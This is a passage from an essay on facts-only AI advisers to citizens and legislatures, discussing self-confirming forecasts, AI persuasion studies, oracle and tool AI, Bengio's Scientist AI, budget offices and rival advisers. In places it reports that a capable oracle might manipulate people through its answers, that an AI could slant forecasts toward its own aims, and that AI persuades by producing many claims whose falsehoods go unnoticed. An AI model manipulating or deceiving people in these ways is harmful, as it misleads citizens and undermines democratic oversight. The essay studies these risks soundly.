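The adviser could publish both forecasts, saying that the party will win 6 per cent of the vote if its supporters expect it to enter parliament and 3 per cent if they do not. This is honest, but it leaves each supporter to guess what the others will expect. Governments can sometimes remove the bad outcome instead. Deposit insurance does this for banks, because depositors who will get their money back anyway have little reason to rush to withdraw it.

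The researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested fixing the scoring problem by hiding a few randomly chosen answers from everyone and training the AI only on those. The AI then gains nothing by influencing the outcome, but its forecasts describe what would happen if nobody read them. Suppose depositors are nervous enough that the bank has a 40 per cent chance of failing when no forecast is published. Publishing that figure would start the run. Most policy forecasts are much safer, since a forecast of road accidents, for example, does not make drivers crash. The danger is in forecasts about elections, markets and anything else that depends on what people expect of one another.

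### How facts change opinions

A forecast can also influence the people who weigh it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first posted in June, compared AI systems with expert persuaders. British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was a person. The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. After the debaters had about eight hours of coaching, during which they could see what the AI would have written in their place, the AI still moved opinions 4.1 points further than they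 did.

The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers made its messages as short and as slow as the debaters' own. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasive effect, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. Participants barely noticed falsehoods, since the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to their sense that the partner had made things up.

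This matters for a facts-only adviser because the AI persuaded by giving information, as the researchers had told it to, and not by flattery or emotional appeals. An adviser forbidden to recommend policies could still supply many facts very quickly, which seems to be what persuades people. However, the AI in the experiment was arguing for one side, and the researchers measured views about policies, not value weights. Someone who supports a policy after learning what it does may have kept the same values, which is how the division is supposed to work.

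The effects also faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted 2,782 participants, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Both studies concern brief encounters, whereas people might consult a trusted adviser every week. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

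Changing someone's opinion is also different from changing what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), giving information about an issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to change behaviour such as signing a petition. Yet when Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI raise money for Save the Children by explaining what a donation achieves, it increased giving more than three times as much as canvassers from a fundraising firm did. Facts about what a person's own action would accomplish can therefore change behaviour a lot, even if facts about the issue alone may do little. A forecast of what a policy would achieve lies somewhere between these two kinds of facts.

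The experiment that comes closest to ordinary factual advice used an AI that nobody had told to persuade. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia summaries and others read accurate summaries by GPT-4o. Those who read the AI's version gave slightly more liberal answers to questions such as whether strikes are appropriate. The difference was 0.1 on a five-point scale, and it was not significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. The result shows that two accurate accounts can lead readers to different opinions, but it doesn't show which account was slanted, because Wikipedia is not a neutral baseline either.

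Looking things up can shift opinions whether or not an AI is involved. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, estimated that as many as 13 per cent of eligible British voters had used chatbots for information relevant to their vote before the 2024 election. They also had 1,147 people research topics such as immigration and climate change, using either a chatbot or a search engine. Both methods made people's views somewhat more progressive, by nearly the same amount. In a further trial, a version of GPT-4o told to be persuasive had no more effect than the standard one. These results are reassuring about the older chatbots tested, but *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that AI summaries above search results moved readers' attitudes and policy preferences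 towards whatever stance the summary took.

Neither Luettgau and colleagues nor Shu and colleagues asked people how much weight they give one result relative to another, so their evidence that facts change values is indirect. A direct test would be to ask Omar this question before and after he reads the forecast, then compare any change in his answer with the change in someone who read different but equally accurate facts.

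In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot intended to change their minds cut the average shift in their views from about 13 points to 6.3. Telling them only that it was an AI had no such effect. An adviser meant to give facts would have no intention to persuade, so that warning would not apply to it.

### The demand for recommendations

Citizens may not want an adviser that stops at the facts. Some Japanese voters already ask chatbots which party to choose, and it is easy to see why. Suppose a chatbot's recommendation has a 95 per cent chance of matching what a voter would have decided after an hour's study. Her vote almost never decides an election, so studying gains her very little. But if everyone relies on chatbots, the errors may all come from one system and point the same way. In a referendum that would have ended 52 to 48, the result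 would reverse if five in every hundred voters switched from the winning side to the losing side.

Legislators want more than facts too. In *Machine Advisors*, Špecián (2024) argues that AI could serve assemblies better than human experts in several respects, since it is available at any hour, can explain a technical field in ordinary language, and can connect fields that specialists keep apart. He also argues that an "accuracy only" conception of advice is misguided, because an adviser has to combine findings, prioritize some views over others, and frame the result for people outside the field. Each of these tasks involves values, so the adviser is most useful when it goes beyond reporting facts.

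A facts-only adviser can make some recommendations and stay within its role. If it tells Omar that a bill is worse than doing nothing, given the weight he has chosen, he can check this with a calculator. But few people have a weight ready, and a product designed for convenience will guess it for them. Lazar and Manuali describe researchers who used survey data from the 2022 Brazilian election to train language models to predict individuals' political preferences, aiming to have the models stand in for those people in collective decisions. A citizen represented this way supplies neither the facts nor the values.

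### Oracles, tools and agents

AI researchers debated a similar restriction long before chatbots became popular. They called a system that only answers questions an oracle AI. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, concluded that an oracle was probably safer than a powerful AI that acts in the world, but warned that a sufficiently capable one might manipulate people through its answers.

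In the same year Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tool AI. A tool works out possible plans and displays them, as a map application shows a route without driving the car. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, replied that displaying a plan offers little protection if the user cannot tell whether the plan is safe. A minister given a thousand-page economic plan by an AI that has always been right is in much the same position.

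In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen added an economic objection. A system that can act without waiting for a person to approve each step is faster and cheaper. It can also become more intelligent by choosing which data to look at and which calculations to run. He concluded that agents would outcompete tools, and the market has since moved in that direction, with the leading AI companies selling systems that browse the web and run code by themselves. Politics is a partial exception, because parliaments don't compete for customers and can insist on voting. But a ministry that already lets software adjust motorway speed limits minute by minute might find it hard to explain why benefit payments should wait for a committee.

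### Bengio's Scientist AI

The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, revived the idea of a non-acting AI in February 2025. He and his coauthors proposed a "Scientist AI" with one part that generates theories that could explain the available data and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no goals of its own. It would treat what people write as evidence about the world and the writers instead of learning to imitate them, because an AI that imitates people may also learn to deceive. Bengio hoped that it could help researchers and also block an AI agent's action when the probability of harm was too high. In June 2025 he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

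This is the closest existing proposal to a facts-only adviser. Sceptics' two main objections are that companies will prefer agents because agents are more useful, as Gwern argues, and that a perfect question-answerer is easy to turn into an agent. A short program could ask it which action would be most likely to win an election, carry out the answer, and ask again. Someone must also decide how probable harm must be before the guardrail blocks an action, which raises Rudner's question of how much evidence is enough.

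If Bengio's design for an AI without goals works, it removes the risk that an adviser slants its forecasts to serve its own aims. The adviser's owners could still choose which questions it answers and which answers they publish. The adviser would also have to choose between forecasts that each make themselves true. For example, predicting that a bank will fail could cause a run on it, while predicting that it will survive could prevent one. Having no goals would not help the adviser choose between them.

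### Central banks and budget offices

Democracies have long given technical work to specialists while trying to keep control of the aims. Since 1997 the British government has set an inflation target, now 2 per cent, and the Bank of England has chosen the interest rates to meet it. Economists call this arrangement instrument independence, as opposed to goal independence. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in a public letter.

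The arrangement helps prevent hidden power because the Bank's target is for one number, which statisticians publish every month. When inflation passed 11 per cent in October 2022, the Bank had clearly missed its target. Few political aims are so easy to check, and even this one leaves room for value judgments. The Bank has some freedom to decide how quickly to bring inflation back to target, and a faster return usually means more job losses. In the United States, Congress told the Federal Reserve to pursue stable prices and maximum employment, but the Fed itself decided in 2012 that stable prices meant 2 per cent inflation.

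Central banks also show one way to handle self-confirming forecasts. In July 2012, as investors sold Spanish and Italian bonds for fear that the euro would break up, Mario Draghi, the head of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve it. Borrowing costs fell, and the bank never had to use the bond-buying programme it then announced. Draghi openly chose one self-confirming outcome over another, and his public office made him answerable for the choice. When an AI finds that either of two forecasts would come true if people believed it, it could refer the choice to a similarly answerable institution.

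A budget office is a closer precedent for an adviser because it doesn't make decisions. The Congressional Budget Office has published estimates without recommending policy for about fifty years, which is the best evidence that an adviser can resist the demand for recommendations. But it serves legislators who have staff and parties to tell them how to vote, while an AI adviser to the public would serve millions of people who have neither.

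The office's estimates remain powerful despite its restraint. President Clinton's health plan would have required people and employers to pay premiums to new regional bodies, and in 1994 the office had to decide whether those premiums belonged in the federal budget. It decided that they did, which made the plan look like a vast expansion of government and helped its opponents. The office recommended nothing, and its decision was defensible on accounting grounds.

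Governments can also bypass the adviser. In September 2022 the British chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without a forecast from the independent Office for Budget Responsibility. Government borrowing costs jumped, and the government soon reversed most of the cuts. A law passed in 2024 lets the office assess major measures without a request from the Treasury. This protects the office from being bypassed but does not address the separate problem of an adviser that says too much.

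### The science court

In 1967 the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what became known as the science court, an institution for settling factual disputes. Experts on each side would argue their case and cross-examine each other before a panel of scientist-judges, who would rule on the facts but make no policy recommendations. In 1976 a presidential advisory group recommended testing the idea, but the government never set up such a court.

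The sociologist Allan Mazur conducted a test by post of part of the idea that facts can be separated from values. In *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, Mazur, Andrew Marino and Robert Becker argue that the two kinds of dispute do not have to be perfectly separate. Values that every side shares can stay mixed into the facts without causing trouble, but blatant value judgments and claims that nobody could refute have to be removed.

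Mazur refereed a dispute over high-voltage power lines in New York State. Marino and Becker, who opposed the lines, first claimed that the lines' fields can affect the human body, that they are likely to, and that nobody can show such effects to be harmless. Experts on the other side objected that these claims were untestable, since refuting the first would mean proving that no effect of any kind is possible. Marino and Becker then claimed instead that people exposed to a line of a certain design for as little as five years would differ from unexposed people in growth, stress, heart and nervous system function, and behaviour, and they listed measurements for each. One of the opposing experts still found this almost impossible to judge, but two others found it specific enough to judge, and disagreed with it. The exchange also settled one point when an expert denied holding a view that his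 opponents had attributed to him.

The attempt failed at the next stage, when the experts who considered the lines safe did not want to take part in a science court, partly because it might give their opponents credibility. One said that the untried procedure might "go wrong". The company that owns an AI adviser can refuse to let it take part, so a government would have to make cross-examination a condition of the contract. An AI referee could also do Mazur's work cheaply for every major bill, turning vague claims into forecasts that someone can score.

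A science court would therefore expose some of the power that comes from forecasts no one can check, but it would not make slow or rare outcomes easier to observe. Mazur did not expect its rulings to change the minds of committed people, but thought they could matter to those who had not taken a side. The court would do little about persuasion or the demand for recommendations, since most citizens would hear about a ruling from someone with an opinion on it.

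### Christiano's four checks

Christiano relies on social conditions more than on a special court. Prijić-Samaržija lists four mechanisms that he thinks keep experts faithful to citizens' aims:

- Solidarity: citizens can trust experts who share their background and their political and moral aims.
- Overlapping understanding: many people understand part of what the experts know, such as a journalist with some economics, and can notice dishonesty.
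- Competition: experts from rival parties look for evidence that the others have left out.
- Sanctions: experts who are incompetent or unfaithful lose trust, support and sometimes their jobs.

Solidarity is a weaker reason to trust an AI than a human expert. A trade unionist can reasonably trust an economist who has spent her life in the union, because it would be hard to pretend for that long. A company needs only an afternoon to make a chatbot sound like a trade unionist to one user and a shopkeeper to the next. Overlapping understanding should work as long as economists can follow the AI's reasoning, but it will weaken if the AI's forecasts come to depend on models that no economist can follow. An AI has no career to lose, so sanctions have to fall on the company. A government could cancel the company's contract if the AI's forecasts were often wrong, but only where somebody can check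 those forecasts against what happened.

Prijić-Samaržija thinks that, besides good mechanisms, citizens need evidence that the mechanisms work, so that they can judge for themselves whether to rely on experts instead of deferring blindly. For an AI adviser, this might mean that a voter need not understand a wage forecast but should be able to look up how the system has done on similar questions and who paid for it.

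### Rival advisers

AI could strengthen competition more than any other check, because a second adviser costs so little. Špecián proposes proceedings in which AI advisers debate each other and provide dissenting opinions to the assembly. If each adviser also published its assumptions, Nadia could see that one forecasts 1.4 million lost jobs and another 0.8 million because they make different assumptions about how strongly employers respond to higher wages, so she would at least know that her vote depends on an open question.

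Rival advisers are particularly useful when one of them uses vague forecasts to hide what it knows. In the example of the hundred laws, a rival that knew as much and opposed the harmful laws would identify them, and citizens would support only the 30 that would eliminate few jobs. This requires rivals with different interests and comparable knowledge. Three products built on the same model would probably share its errors, and AI analysts from different companies may share habits too.

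Two advisers protect an assembly from persuasion better than one if each can make its case at the same speed. But the number of claims seems to matter more than their accuracy, and a well-funded adviser could still make far more claims than a poorer one, so the assembly might cap the length of answers. Hackenburg and colleagues' result with the slowed-down AI suggests that a cap could have a large effect.

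Competition between advisers can do harm when forecasts are self-confirming. If one adviser gives the bank a 10 per cent chance of failing and its rival says 98 per cent, nervous depositors may act on the second figure and withdraw their money. If the bank then fails, the rival will have the better score.

Competition also increases the demand for recommendations. A voter who finds forecasts tedious can switch to an adviser that tells her how to vote. A legislature could limit its own advisers to facts, but would have much less control over the ones that citizens use at home.
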